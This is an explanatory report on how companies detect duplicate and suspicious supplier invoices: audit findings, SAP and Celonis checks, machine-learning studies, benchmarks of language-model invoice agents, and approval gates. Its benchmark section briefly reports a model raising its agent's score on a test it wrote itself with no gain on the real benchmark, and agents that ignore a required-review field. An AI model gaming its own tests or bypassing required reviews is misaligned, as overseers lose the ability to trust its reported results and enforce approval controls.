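# Human approval of AI-flagged invoices: duplicate and fraud detection in accounts payable

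## How can a company pay the same invoice twice?

Accounts payable is the department, and the process, that records and pays what an organisation owes its suppliers. Companies increasingly use an invoice agent for part of this work. An invoice agent is AI software that carries out several steps by itself, such as reading a bill, matching it to the company's records and drafting the accounting entry. If a bill looks like a repeat of an earlier one, or otherwise suspicious, the agent flags it and a person (the reviewer) decides whether to pay. The most obvious loss that flagging can prevent is a duplicate payment, in which the company pays twice for the same goods or services. This usually starts with a duplicate invoice, which is a second record or submission of a bill the company has already entered.

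Accounting software blocks the simplest duplicate payments. The ones that get through are easier to understand if we first follow one invoice through the correct payment process.

### From order to payment

Suppose a manufacturer is buying 100 pump seals at $40 each. Its purchasing staff first issue a purchase order, which states the items, quantity and price the company has agreed to. The order goes into the enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, the central business software that also holds receipts, invoices, payments and supplier records. A supplier record contains the supplier's name, address, tax number and the bank account that receives payment.

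The seals arrive and the warehouse records the receipt. The supplier then sends invoice 1042 for $4,000, and a clerk types it in or software reads it. The three-way match compares the invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received. If quantities and prices agree across all three, the invoice can move on. In its *Accounts Payable Guide* (2021), the Washington State Auditor's Office tells local governments not to drop this step to save time. Its checklist for every payment also has staff confirm that the goods were for a business purpose, that the accounting codes make sense, and that the invoice is not a duplicate.

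The next step is approval, for which organisations usually keep a list of approvers, each with a dollar limit. Under the Washington checklist, an invoice needs its own approval only if a purchase order has not already authorised the spending, so a bill that matches its order may be paid without a manager ever reading it. Staff then post the invoice, which means recording the debt in the general ledger, the organisation's main book of accounts. The payment goes out in the next payment run, a weekly or monthly batch, and a supervisor should compare the scheduled payments with those actually made.

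Segregation of duties is the rule that no one person or account may create, approve and pay the same transaction. The Washington guide goes further and separates four roles: authorising, recording, handling the money or goods, and reconciling the bank account. Real offices can fall short of that. The Jacksonville Council Auditor's Office, in its *City Accounts Payable Audit*, counted 457 changes that the Florida city's accounting staff had made to suppliers' bank details over 19 months. One employee, whose job was creating the payments, made 398 of them. The auditors found payments accurate overall, but anyone in that position could divert a supplier's money by changing the bank details and then creating the payment.

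### Where the second payment comes from

Most accounting programs warn the user when an invoice has the same number, date and supplier as an earlier one, so a duplicate can get through if any of the three is entered differently.

Duplicate payments usually start when a supplier resubmits an invoice. If the manufacturer is slow to pay, for example, the supplier might send invoice 1042 again. The duplicate warning appears if a clerk enters the number as 1042, but the software treats 01042 or INV-1042 as a new invoice. Some suppliers also change the number on the second copy. The Washington State Auditor's Office pointed out in *Paying vendors twice is a problem* (2022) that the risk grows when several departments enter invoices, because two of them can receive the same invoice and type its number differently.

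The same office explains that most software looks for a repeated invoice number only within a single supplier record. If staff enter one copy of an invoice under "Acme Seals" and another under "The Acme Seals Co.", the software can miss the duplicate even though the numbers are identical. Jacksonville's auditors found two customer refunds, totaling $293.62, that staff had recorded twice under slightly different names. The bank paid each refund only once, so the city lost no money. Audit Scotland's *The National Fraud Initiative in Scotland 2026* (2026) covers a data-matching exercise across Scottish public bodies, which for this reason includes a search for suppliers with more than one record.

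A company can also pay an invoice twice because it first paid the wrong supplier. The manufacturer pays a firm with a similar name, the real supplier complains, and the manufacturer pays again. Riad Ali, the city auditor of Richmond, Virginia, lists this among the common causes of duplicate payments in *Continuous Monitoring* (2026). The first payment is the mistake, so refusing the later invoice would leave the real supplier unpaid.

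Duplicates are also harder to spot when an invoice has no purchase order. An order closes once the supplier has billed everything the company received, so any further invoice against it stands out. Some payment requests also lack an invoice number, so staff have to make one up, and they don't always use the same number when the request comes in again. About 26% of the duplicates that Ali confirmed in Richmond had no purchase order.

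Roughly three quarters did have one, though. Part of the explanation may be orders that stay open for a while. Say the seals come in two lots of 50, and the supplier bills $2,000 for each lot. A second copy of the first bill, under a slightly different number, would match the second delivery on supplier, quantity and price. The Arizona General Accounting Office (2022) tells state agencies to have procedures for orders that arrive in several shipments, and to pay from invoices and never from statements, since a statement lists amounts that separate invoices have already billed.

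Some second payments involve no second invoice. In September 2023 a Jacksonville employee tried to delete a Medicaid payment on the state's website and entered the correct one the same day. The deletion failed, and the city paid $1,340,007.83 twice. In Richmond, staff voided three duplicate payments worth $9,680.11, but the city's system sent them out again the same day because it could not cancel invoices whose purchase orders had been finally closed. Finance staff hadn't known about this limitation. Software that screens only incoming invoices would have missed both the Medicaid payment and the reissued Richmond payments.

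### Honest duplicates, deliberate ones and other suspicious invoices

Everything above can happen by accident, but thieves can exploit the same gaps. NetSuite, which sells ERP software, describes outsiders who resubmit a bill with a small change to the date or number, and employees who create duplicates on purpose, sometimes with an outside accomplice. The Journal of Accountancy (2017) warns of "pay-and-return schemes", in which an employee deliberately overpays a genuine supplier, asks for the excess back and keeps the refund. An honest duplicate and a deliberate one can look identical in the ledger, so a flag shows the reviewer that two records are similar but not why.

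Deliberate billing fraud by employees is common among the frauds that investigators report. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases of fraud by people against their own employers. Billing schemes appear in 21% of them, with a median loss of $90,000. This category is much wider than duplicates, since it also includes invented suppliers and inflated bills. The survey covers only frauds that were caught, so it doesn't measure what share of all invoices are fraudulent.

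An invoice agent may also flag bills that aren't duplicates. One kind comes from a false supplier, a business that exists only on paper or never delivered what it bills for. Another lists changed bank details. The supplier is real and the debt may be too, but the account belongs to somebody else. Katie Elliott of Bottomline, a payments company, warns in PYMNTS's *Why B2B Payments Need Proof Beyond the Invoice* (2026) that a convincing invoice and a familiar email address no longer establish who should get the money. In a third kind, someone splits a $12,000 purchase into three invoices of $4,000 so that each stays below the limit at which a more senior person must approve. Those three can easily look like duplicates when the real problem is the avoided approval.

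### How often it happens

There is no good general figure for duplicate payments. Ali quotes published estimates that between 0.08% and 2% of an organisation's annual disbursements (its outgoing payments) "may be duplicate or erroneous", and cites four sources. One of them, the Washington State Auditor's Office, gives a range of 0.8% to 2%, whose lower end is ten times as high. Richmond's 0.08% may be a misplaced decimal point. The Washington office attributes its range to unnamed "industry experts".

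Much of the range seems to come from APQC, a non-profit that collects benchmarks from companies. APQC's *Percentage of total annual number of disbursements processed which are duplicate* has a median of 1.5% across 1,686 companies. That benchmark measures the share of payments rather than money, and it counts other errors, such as a wrong amount, along with duplicates. NetSuite reports the figure differently, attributing a range of 1% to 2.5% to APQC. So the four sources are probably closer to repeating one survey than to providing four separate measurements.

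Auditors who count confirmed duplicates find far fewer. Ali's office confirmed 50 among 237,261 invoices over two financial years, or about 0.02%. Those duplicates totaled $5.76 million out of roughly $5.4 billion, or about 0.1% by value, but a single $5.09 million wire transfer that the city sent twice made up 88% of the duplicate total. These figures are a minimum because the auditors searched for only two patterns and followed up only a sample of the invoices that matched them.

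In Scotland, public bodies reported 260 duplicate payments worth £1.1 million in the 2024/25 exercise, up from 146 worth £0.8 million two years earlier. Audit Scotland attributes the rise partly to late reviews of the previous round's matches, and says many bodies also followed up their matches with better focus. The count depends a good deal on how thoroughly people check. True duplicates are probably well below 1% of payments in most organisations, but that is a guess based on a handful of public bodies, and a company with messy supplier records could have a much higher rate.

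Trustmi, a New York payment security vendor, reviewed one year of ERP records at a private global company with 20 business entities in 15 countries. Bacudo (2026) reported in *Trustmi says USD $5 billion in payment errors detected* that the review found about 85 probable duplicate invoices. The company paid both copies in 59 of those cases, and the second payments totaled roughly $560,000. Trustmi has a commercial interest in finding that existing controls fail. The review also inferred the duplicates from similar supplier details, amounts and invoice numbers, and did not establish whether the company later recovered any of the money, so these are not confirmed losses.

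In 61% of the 59 cases, the two invoice numbers differed because of added letters, different formatting or a revision mark, which is the failure the Washington auditors describe. In 58% of the cases, the second copy entered the system within a week of the first, and more than half of the pairs cleared in the same payment run. This timing looks more like one invoice arriving by two routes, or two people entering it, than a supplier sending a reminder after a month or two.

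Eight in ten of the invoices that the company paid twice had gone through the standard purchase-order process. Trustmi takes this as evidence that matching and approval are not enough by themselves, which is fair, since about 47 cases got past them. It doesn't show that matching is useless, though. Working out how much protection a purchase order gives requires the share of all invoices that had one, and neither this figure nor Richmond's 26% comes with it. If eight in ten of all the company's invoices had a purchase order, invoices with and without one were equally likely to be paid twice. If nearly all did, the invoices without one were riskier.

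### The approval gate

An approval gate is a point in the process that an invoice or payment cannot pass until an authorised person approves it. Examples include a manager signing off an invoice, a supervisor releasing a payment run, and a reviewer deciding on a bill that an invoice agent has flagged and held.

The main reason to check an invoice before paying it is that money is hard to recover afterwards. *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025), a National Audit Office report on British government spending, notes that stopping a wrong payment can be more cost-effective than recovering it, because recovery is expensive, slow and often fails. Its evidence covers benefits, tax and grants as well as supplier payments. *Tips to Prevent Duplicate Payments*, accounts payable guidance from the Massachusetts Office of the Comptroller, warns departments that they can lose the chance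 to recover money if they delay.

Richmond recovered about 98% of its duplicate money, but nearly all of that came from one $5 million wire transfer. Auditors found another 27 duplicates, worth $151,730, that nobody had noticed before. As of the May 2026 report, departments had reported recovering only $10,142 of that money. Small duplicates are harder to notice than a $5 million loss and can go undetected for a year or more.

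Software could stop a suspected duplicate payment on its own, but a human reviewer is useful because invoices that look like duplicates are often valid. A supplier can deliver two identical orders in a week and correctly bill the same amount for each. If software automatically refused the second bill, the company would leave a real debt unpaid. A reviewer can call the supplier, ask the warehouse what arrived, or find the contract that explains both bills, and can also answer for the decision afterwards.

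However, holding invoices for approval delays payment, sometimes past the due date. In Jacksonville, 23% of a random sample of 200 invoices missed the 45-day limit in Florida law, for reasons that included late receipts and departments passing invoices along slowly. Late payment also prompts suppliers to send a second copy, so holding too many valid invoices for too long will create some duplicates.

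## How does software spot a duplicate or suspicious invoice?

The four main methods software uses to compare invoices are exact rules, fuzzy matching, supervised learning and language-model agents. A company may use several together. How often the software misses a duplicate or holds up a valid invoice depends on the method.

To compare them, suppose Acme Seals sends invoice 1042, dated 3 March, for $4,000. Another department receives a second copy numbered INV-1042 and dated 5 March, with the same supplier and amount. Nobody enters a purchase order for the second copy, so the three-way match can't stop it.

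A detection method's precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and its recall is the share of real duplicates that it flags. Loosening a rule tends to raise recall and lower precision, because the looser rule flags more real duplicates but also more valid invoices.

### Exact rules

An exact rule flags an invoice only if certain fields are identical to those of an earlier one. SAP, a German company that makes widely used ERP systems, builds such a check into its software. SAP's *Change Duplicate Invoice Check From AND to OR Condition For Supplier Invoices* explains that the check in S/4HANA Cloud Public Edition, the standardised cloud version of its current system, flags an invoice only if every configured field matches. The article responds to a request for a warning whenever the supplier and any one of the date, amount or invoice number match, but SAP does not offer that option.

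The system therefore misses the Acme pair if the company has included the invoice number, which SAP calls the reference, in the duplicate check. *Adjusting Further Customizing Settings in Invoice Verification*, from SAP's training course, gives another example, in which two invoices have the same supplier, date, amount and currency, but one has the reference a2b3c4 and the other ab23c4. If the check includes the reference, the system does not treat the second invoice as a duplicate.

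A company can leave the reference out of the check, in which case SAP ERP (the older product) and S/4HANA compare amounts instead. The check still misses the Acme pair if it includes the invoice date, since the two dates differ. If the company leaves out the date as well, the check flags the pair, but it also flags every other $4,000 bill from Acme in the same currency. That would produce many false flags for a supplier with regular, identical orders.

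The check also depends on settings that are easy to overlook. It runs only for suppliers whose records have it switched on. The company also chooses whether a match produces an error, which blocks the invoice, or a warning, which a clerk can dismiss. A member of SAP's product support team who has handled complaints about unexpected duplicates since 2020 could explain them all by a few causes, often a missing setting. SAP's *Supplier Invoice Duplication Check* warns that if an invoice was posted before the check was switched on, a later copy won't trigger a match.

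SAP's articles contradict each other on whether the Public Edition compares amounts. According to the article on the "any-one-of" request, the amount is always part of the check. According to SAP's *Duplicate invoice error when re-uploading invoices after credit memo cancellation*, it isn't a standard field. The second article covers corrected invoices that the system rejects because they reuse the original number, and it recommends adding a suffix such as -CORR or -2. That's sensible for a genuine correction, but adding the same suffix to a real duplicate would get it past the check.

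### Invoices that arrive through an interface

An invoice agent often sends data to the ERP system through an API (application programming interface), a channel between two programs, rather than the screen a clerk uses. SAP designed its duplicate check for the clerk. SAP's *No Duplicate Invoice Check for API Posting* says that the Public Edition has no duplicate check for invoices that arrive through an API, and that this is the expected behaviour.

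But SAP's software also has two messages, M8 804 and M8 805, for when the system has not created an invoice automatically because a potential duplicate exists. Whether they appear depends on the edition, the settings and, apparently, the route.

| Edition | How the invoice enters | Duplicate check |
|---|---|---|
| SAP ERP and S/4HANA | A clerk types it in | Yes, with the supplier setting on |
| SAP ERP and S/4HANA | Automated supplier-invoice interfaces | Only after the company installs a correction and activates M8 804 and M8 805 |
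| S/4HANA | Journal-entry API | None |
| Public Edition | A clerk types it in | Yes, with the supplier setting on |
| Public Edition | Excel upload, or SAP's Ariba purchasing network | Yes, with M8 804 and M8 805 active |
| Public Edition | Accounting API | None |

According to SAP's *BAPI/EDI/API*, SAP ERP and S/4HANA don't check invoices from automated interfaces. The support specialist's remedy is to install a correction, note 2689288, and then set both messages to "error", because SAP ships them switched off.

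The documentation is less clear about the Public Edition. Two of the articles above say it doesn't check automated entry, but *Supplier Invoice Duplication Check* lists M8 804 and M8 805 as the messages to configure for background processing. SAP's *Duplicate Supplier Invoice via Ariba not blocked after prior S/4 HANA invoice* describes an invoice that a company posted once by hand and once through Ariba. SAP attributes the missed duplicate to the unconfigured messages and tells the customer to set them to "error" and test again.

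Most likely, uploads and Ariba invoices go through the background check, while invoices posted through an API that writes directly to the accounts do not. SAP files the article on API posting under its accounting interface, and its S/4HANA article of the same title names the journal-entry API. But the article on the "any-one-of" request doesn't distinguish between these routes. A company can test its own system by sending a known duplicate through the route its agent uses.

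If that route has no check, the ERP system will accept even an invoice with the same number, date and amount as an existing one. SAP tells customers to search the existing invoices before calling the API, so whoever builds the agent is responsible for duplicate control. A company that replaces typing with an agent can lose its existing duplicate check without anyone changing a setting. The reviewer may not notice, because an invoice that nobody checked for duplicates has no warning on it, just like a clean one.

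### Fuzzy matching

Fuzzy matching also accepts values that are nearly the same. That would help with most of the double payments in Trustmi's review, where the two invoice numbers weren't identical. Celonis, a German company whose software analyses records from ERP systems, publishes its rules in *Algorithm and default search patterns for the object-centric Duplicate Invoice Checker*. The checker compares four fields and groups two invoices as possible duplicates if all four match exactly, or if three match exactly and the fourth is similar.

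| Field | What counts as similar by default | Celonis's example |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier name | Close spelling, after removing punctuation and terms such as "LLC" | Celonis SE and Celonis GmbH |
| Invoice number | Up to three extra characters, one number inside the other, swapped characters, or a common scanning error | AR-AMC1234 and AR-MAC1234 |
| Date | Up to seven days apart, day and month swapped, or June confused with July or September with October | 2 July and 8 July |
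| Amount | A small difference or swapped digits | 5,135.50 and 5,153.50 |

Celonis says the seven-day limit comes from experience with customers.

In the Acme pair, the invoice numbers count as similar because INV-1042 contains 1042, and the dates are only two days apart. The default patterns allow only one field to be inexact, so they would match a pair with either difference alone but miss this one, which has both. In a similar example from Celonis, the checker does not group two invoices that share a number and an amount, where one is dated 10 June from Celonis SE and the other 10 July from Celonis GmbH.

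A customer can write a custom pattern that lets both the number and the date vary. It would catch the Acme pair, but it would also flag two genuine $4,000 bills numbered 1024 and 1042 and dated in the same week. A third record can sometimes link the pair as well. If someone had also entered INV-1042 with the date 3 March, that record would match each of the other two with one inexact field, and the checker would group all three.

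After forming the groups, the software uses machine learning to give each a confidence score, the estimated probability that it contains a true duplicate. Reviewers can sort and filter by the score to start with the likelier cases, but scoring doesn't find duplicates that no pattern has grouped. Customers can also narrow the search beforehand, for example by excluding invoices below a certain value or with short, repeating numbers. This saves work, but the software will miss any duplicates among the excluded invoices.

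Celonis publishes no precision or recall figures with these patterns, so they show how the method works but not how accurate it is. The check runs when new invoice records load from the ERP system, and the company may already have paid by then. Celonis' *Duplicate Invoice Checker User Guide (object-centric)* tells reviewers to block and reverse an unpaid duplicate, or to ask the supplier for a credit if the company has already paid.

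### Supervised learning

In supervised learning, a model finds patterns in examples that people have labelled, here as duplicate or not. In *Supervised machine learning techniques for data matching based on similarity metrics* (2020), Verschuuren, Palazzo and colleagues tried this on real invoices from a range of industries. FISCAL Technologies, a British vendor of duplicate-detection software, supplied the data and employed three of the six authors.

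Comparing every invoice with every other is impractical because *n* invoices form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or about 500 billion for a company with a million invoices. The researchers instead used blocking, which sorts invoices into overlapping groups that share a field value and compares them only within a group. The Acme invoices share a supplier and an amount, so they would be compared. A duplicate that shares no field value with its original would not be, though the researchers considered this very unlikely.

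The software then scores the similarity of each pair on several measures, from 0 (nothing alike) to 1 (identical). One measure uses Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. Turning 1042 into INV-1042 takes four insertions. Dividing four by the eight characters of the longer invoice number and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity of 0.5. An exact-match comparison of the two numbers gives 0, while the supplier and amount each score 1.

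The model turns the whole list into a probability that the pair is a duplicate, and the software flags pairs above a chosen threshold. Unlike the Celonis defaults, this method sets no fixed limit on how many fields may differ. If the training examples include many bills that were sent again with a new prefix and a slightly later date, the Acme pair could score highly.

Verschuuren and colleagues compared two kinds of model, a boosted decision tree and a neural network, with FISCAL's commercial tool. The boosted decision tree is a sequence of 200 small decision trees, each trained to reduce the errors left by the ones before it. The neural network passes the scores through layers of weighted connections. The researchers trained both on equal numbers of duplicates and non-duplicates. They then tested each model on one client's data at a time, using only clients whose invoices it had not trained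 on, with about 100 non-duplicate pairs for every duplicate.

The boosted tree performed best and could improve on FISCAL's tool at any volume of invoices. The neural network performed about as well as the tool, but did so over a wider range of thresholds. The researchers reported a large number of false positives, which they attributed to the imbalance between duplicates and non-duplicates.

They also declined to sum up any of the tools in a single number, because companies weigh the two kinds of error differently. A common way of setting that weight is the F-score:

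F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Setting β to 1 gives precision and recall equal importance, while setting it to 5 makes recall five times as important as precision. A large company might prefer the higher setting because it has enough reviewers to check more false flags.

This is one of the few public tests on real duplicate invoices, and it is now six years old. Newer supervised work tends to cover related tasks. In *Automatic Procurement Fraud Detection with Machine Learning*, Bai and Qiu (2023) trained neural networks on purchases made at SF Express, a Chinese delivery company, between 2015 and 2017. They used nine features per purchase and tested the models on more than 50,000 samples. They found the models useful, with room for improvement, but a fraudulent purchase may involve only one invoice, so the result is only weak evidence about finding duplicates.

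### Language-model agents

A language-model agent can read the original documents, whereas the methods so far compare fields that someone has already entered. The agent combines a model that reads and writes text with tools such as a search of the ERP system. For the Acme pair, it could open both bills, confirm that both charge for the same 100 seals, and find only one delivery in the warehouse records. It could then flag the second bill and write the reviewer a note explaining why. If the second bill referred to a different delivery, the agent could report that instead.

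It is less clear how reliably agents do this. Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026), who work at Uniphore, a vendor of business AI, ran the most direct test, *AppSci-Bench*. They asked AI models to build agents for seven business tasks, including one that involved reviewing supplier invoices against contracts and company policy and flagging the ones a person should stop. Flagging the right invoices among 60 made up 60% of the score, naming the fault 20%, and giving a reason that a reviewer could act on 20%. Each model built the agent three times, and the researchers counted the lowest of the three scores on each invoice.

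Scores on the invoice task ranged from 0 to 97%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got 97% in one software setup, 82% in another and 26% in a third. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 81% using the company's own coding tool, but 11% or less in the researchers' setup. Two weaker models scored zero. A single unusable build out of three reduces the score for the whole task to zero, so the low scores may reflect broken software as much as bad judgement about invoices. The 97% score means that all three agents got nearly everything right.

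Several kinds of fault didn't appear in the invoices available during the build, so the model had to ask a simulated business user what to look for. A real agent faces the same problem when a company's policy is out of date or unwritten. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on correcting agents' instructions, includes an example with a $45,000 invoice. The agent's instructions predate a rule that the procurement department must review anything over $25,000. A field in the supplier's record also marks the review as required, but the instructions don't mention that field, so the agent ignores it and continues.

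A company also can't rely on tests written by the software's builder. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve its invoice agent, and the agent's score rose by 55 points on a test the model had written itself but didn't change on the benchmark.

Bookkeeping tests suggest that consistency is also a problem. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks written by accountants. The project was by Mercor, an AI data company, and Ramp, which sells finance software. In July 2026 the best model met 56% of the grading criteria overall, and 59% on data entry, which includes posting suppliers' bills. No model completed more than 2.6% of the tasks correctly in all eight attempts. The tasks averaged nearly 14 criteria each and were broader than deciding whether two bills are the same, so an agent that only flags duplicates should do better. Still, an agent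 could handle one invoice correctly and later fail on a very similar one.

The rate of false flags varies widely between models. *FinVerBench* (2026) tested whether models could find errors planted in financial statements, a related task. Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms, whereas Llama 4 Maverick wrongly flagged 51% of the correct statements and Qwen 3 235B flagged 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 also found every planted error at first, but many had odd decimal places that made them easier to spot. Once the researchers rounded them, it found 79%. All three models are older, but a company that tests an agent on made-up duplicates could likewise overestimate how many real ones it will catch.

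#### Agents compared with rules

A language model isn't necessarily better at finding errors than a good set of rules. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, tested both on the accounts and tax filings of invented Brazilian companies, with duplicated postings among the planted errors. They calculated cost as the expected fines for missed errors plus R$250 (Brazilian reais) of wasted work for each false flag. With clean scans, the strongest rules cost R$108 per company and the best agent R$5,699. With noisy scans, the gap narrowed, with the rules at R$4,937 and the agent at R$5,986, because the software that the rules rely on to turn scanned pages into text made more mistakes.

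In a later round of experiments, adding an agent's findings to those of the rules produced 9 more correct flags and 123 more false ones. Another arrangement used the agent's model only to transcribe each page and flagged invoices using the rules alone. This cost less than combining the two sets of findings in 54 of 60 simulated companies and more in none. The authors treat this round as exploratory because one of its built-in validity checks failed.

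The results fit a system in which a model reads the invoices and fixed rules decide which ones to flag. In one test, delivery stamps gave the month as a word, which the rules couldn't parse, so they missed all 15 errors that depended on those dates. The agent found all 15. When the researchers reworded three other kinds of error, the agent found only 20 of 45. For the Acme pair, a model could read the number from each bill, drop the prefix and pass 1042 to a rule that compares supplier, number and amount. The rule would then flag the second copy every time.

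Running the rules on every invoice also seems safer than letting the agent choose when to use them. In Theodoro and Theodoro's first experiment, the agents had the rules available as a tool, but in roughly 40% of runs they used up their 60 permitted tool calls without reporting anything. That experiment accidentally exposed information about the planted errors, so it's a poor measure of skill, but the leak should have made the task easier. In *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale*, a simulation study at SAP, Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee (2026) found that systems that hand out work to specialist agents scored lower with 200 agents to choose from than with fewer than ten. This matters for invoice review because the reviewer gets no duplicate flag if the system never calls the agent that looks for duplicates.

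Records can also change while an agent is working. In one *AGIBenchmark* (2026) task, an agent does a three-way match on six invoices, and partway through, a correction to a goods receipt means one invoice no longer matches. The system also returns "submitted" after the first posting, so the agent has to check the ledger to see whether the posting went through. An agent that skips this check might post the invoice again and create a duplicate.

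### Suspicious invoices that aren't duplicates

Comparing pairs of invoices won't expose a fake supplier that bills only once. To find one, companies can use anomaly detection, which looks for records that are unlike the rest. It needs no labelled examples, which helps because most companies have few confirmed frauds.

One common method, the isolation forest, repeatedly splits the data at random points. A typical $4,000 bill takes many splits to separate because it sits among many similar ones. A $90,000 bill from a supplier that normally charges $4,000 separates after a few, so it gets a high anomaly score. Both Acme invoices would probably look ordinary, since the amount and supplier are normal, so anomaly detection is a poor substitute for matching.

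*Applied Machine Learning to Anomaly Detection in Enterprise Purchase Processes* (Herreros-Martínez, Magdalena-Benedicto and colleagues, 2024) tested several such methods on about 66,000 real purchase records from two companies. Even after the researchers dropped two techniques that flagged too many records, checking one field at a time marked 8% to 17% of the first company's transactions as outliers, depending on how categories were converted into numbers. Thousands of cases were too many to investigate, so the researchers combined the methods into a ranking and proposed tools to explain why each case stood out. The data had no fraud labels, so it is unknown how many of the top-ranked cases were real problems.

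*AuditCopilot* (2025) tested detection methods on 5,000 artificial journal entries (the individual records in a company's ledger), 50 of which were known anomalies. Traditional audit rules found all 50 but also flagged 942 normal entries. An isolation forest found all 50 with 169 false flags, and a small language model, Gemma 2B, found 49 with 685. By these counts, about 5% of the rules' flags were correct, compared with about 23% of the isolation forest's. The published precision for the rules is much higher, at 0.53, but that figure seems to average in how often the rules were right about entries they did not flag.

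Simple rules can catch some suspicious invoices. Software can compare the bank account on a bill with the one in the supplier's record, or check whether several small recent bills from one supplier together exceed an approval limit. These rules catch only schemes that someone has anticipated. Anomaly detection can find others by flagging unusual invoices, but these are often for legitimate purchases.

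### How reviewers' verdicts become training labels

A supervised model needs people to tell it which flags were right, and in accounts payable reviewers often do this. Verschuuren and colleagues took their labels from the feedback of FISCAL's customers. In Celonis's software, a reviewer marks each group "Duplicate" or "No Duplicate", and the results are used in an overview of how accurate the checker has been. Simon Riezebos, who develops apps at Celonis, writes that the company can later use the false duplicates customers mark to improve the checker.

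Good labels do seem to help. Kadam (2024), in *Enhancing Financial Fraud Detection with Human-in-the-Loop Feedback and Feedback Propagation*, studied 1.25 million online payments at Vesta, a payment company. Experts labelled a few thousand of them, with cross-checks and periodic reviews to correct mistakes. Retraining on these labels raised the recall of one of the strongest models from 0.87 to 0.92. The study covered payment fraud rather than duplicate invoices, and a clerk clearing a queue before the weekly payment run may be less careful than experts whose labels are checked.

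Suppose a reviewer approves INV-1042 without looking and the software records "No Duplicate". The pair becomes an example of two valid invoices. After enough such verdicts, the model gives lower scores to pairs that differ by a prefix and a couple of days, and stops flagging them. The accuracy overview also counts the correct flag as a false one. Celonis has a filter for groups that a reviewer closed without choosing a label, but it can't detect a carelessly chosen label.

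Some systems also use a verdict on one payment to score related payments. Kadam's method gives a payment that an expert calls fraudulent a score of 100 and passes part of that score to payments that share details such as an email address or phone number. If the link has half the maximum strength and the two payments are 80% similar, the second payment receives 100 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 points. This added another two percentage points of recall for the same model. A mistaken verdict would spread in the same way, so one wrong accusation could raise the scores of several honest suppliers' invoices. Kadam measured the benefit of careful labels but not the damage from careless ones, so the size of this risk is unknown.

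Even careful reviewers leave a gap in the training data, because they mostly judge invoices that the software has flagged. A duplicate that the software misses goes unreviewed unless an auditor or the supplier finds it later. If the company treats every unflagged invoice as valid when it retrains the model, each missed duplicate becomes another example of a valid invoice.

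## What do invoice agents do alone, and where must a person approve?

A company can require a person's approval at five points between receiving a supplier's first bill and paying it. Some invoice agents stop at an early point and leave the rest to people, while others take an invoice most of the way to payment unless something looks wrong. Most of the evidence here is vendors' own documentation, which describes how the products are meant to work but not how customers have set them up or how carefully reviewers use them.

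### The five gates

| Gate | What approval allows | What the company can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a supplier | Staff or software can enter the supplier's bills and pay its bank account | Block the supplier record before any payment |
| Turning a draft into an invoice | The bill becomes a document in the ERP system, ready for posting | Correct or delete the unposted invoice |
| Posting the invoice | The debt enters the general ledger | Reverse it with a second entry, which leaves both on the books |
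| Lifting a payment hold | The next payment run can include the invoice | Restore the hold, if the run hasn't started |
| Releasing the payment run | The bank receives instructions to pay | Cancel before the bank acts, or else ask for the money back |

The order can vary. Some companies approve an invoice before posting it, while others post it immediately and hold the payment until someone approves.

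Approving a new supplier can hide a duplicate invoice. Suppose the second copy of Acme's bill carries the name "The Acme Seals Co.", and the agent can't find a supplier by that name, so it asks to create one. If the reviewer approves, Acme will have two supplier records, and any check that only compares invoices within one record will miss the duplicate. There may be no flag at this point, so the reviewer has to notice that Acme is already in the system.

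Until the payment run, the company can fix a mistake in its own records. After that, it depends on the bank or the supplier to fix it. Even cancelling a payment can fail, as it did with Richmond's voided duplicates. Duplicates are also hard to spot at the final approval, because the person releasing the run may see hundreds of payments listed by supplier and amount, without the invoices.

### What happens if the reviewer does nothing

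Two products can flag the same duplicate and still differ in what happens if nobody responds.

The weakest kind of flag is a warning that the user can click past. SAP's duplicate message can be set to work this way. In software from d.velop, a German document-management company, the user must accept the duplicate warning and type a justification, which the software records in the invoice's log. Someone can check the justification later, but the person processing the invoice can still continue without anyone else's approval.

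A held invoice stays unpaid until someone decides what to do with it. *Confirm whether an invoice is a duplicate*, from the workflow software company ServiceNow, describes this process for an invoice with the status "Suspected duplicate". An accounts payable specialist opens the case, reviews the possible matches on a separate tab and selects either "Not a duplicate" or "Confirm duplicate". Once the specialist confirms the choice, the invoice is accepted or the case closes. If the specialist is away, payment of a valid invoice may be delayed, but a suspected duplicate isn't paid without review.

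Under release by default, the invoice moves towards payment unless someone objects in time. This works if people reliably see the flag. Sage Intacct, an accounting product, marks transactions with unusual amounts or unfamiliar supplier email addresses so that reviewers can investigate before posting. However, the column with these marks is hidden by default, so reviewers don't see them in the invoice list unless they use a custom view that includes it.

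The last kind of check happens after the invoice is recorded in the accounts, and often after payment. Oracle's *Overview of Payables Invoice Audit Listing* describes a report that finance staff run periodically to find invoices entered more than once for the same supplier. It can catch duplicates that earlier checks missed, but if the company has already paid, the reviewer can only start recovering the money.

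### Celonis's review screen

The Duplicate Invoice Checker from Celonis provides a detailed review screen alongside the payment process without holding up payments. It opens on a list of matched groups, ordered by a priority score that the company can configure. The list gives each group's match type, number of documents and confidence score. The estimated value of all the duplicates in the open groups appears at the top.

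When the reviewer selects a group, its documents appear with a row of fields to fill in. The reviewer first changes the status from "Open" to "In Progress", so colleagues know someone is investigating, and then opens the documents to compare them. If one is a duplicate, the reviewer labels both that document and the group. Other fields record why the duplicate happened and how the team resolved it. The reviewer can also add comments and see earlier changes to the group's fields.

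None of this labelling cancels the invoice, which the reviewer still has to block and reverse separately. If a group sits in the open list for two weeks, the company could pay one of its invoices in the meantime.

Celonis explains that a group can appear well after its stated detection date, usually because a filter hid it until the invoice data changed. The software keeps the original date, so someone checking the record later might think a reviewer ignored the group for a month, when the reviewer couldn't see it.

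### Do Not Pay

The US Treasury's Do Not Pay service has similar limits on a much larger scale. Federal agencies use it to check the people and businesses they pay against databases such as death records and lists of firms barred from government contracts. The service mainly verifies eligibility for payment, so it is a related case rather than evidence about duplicate invoices.

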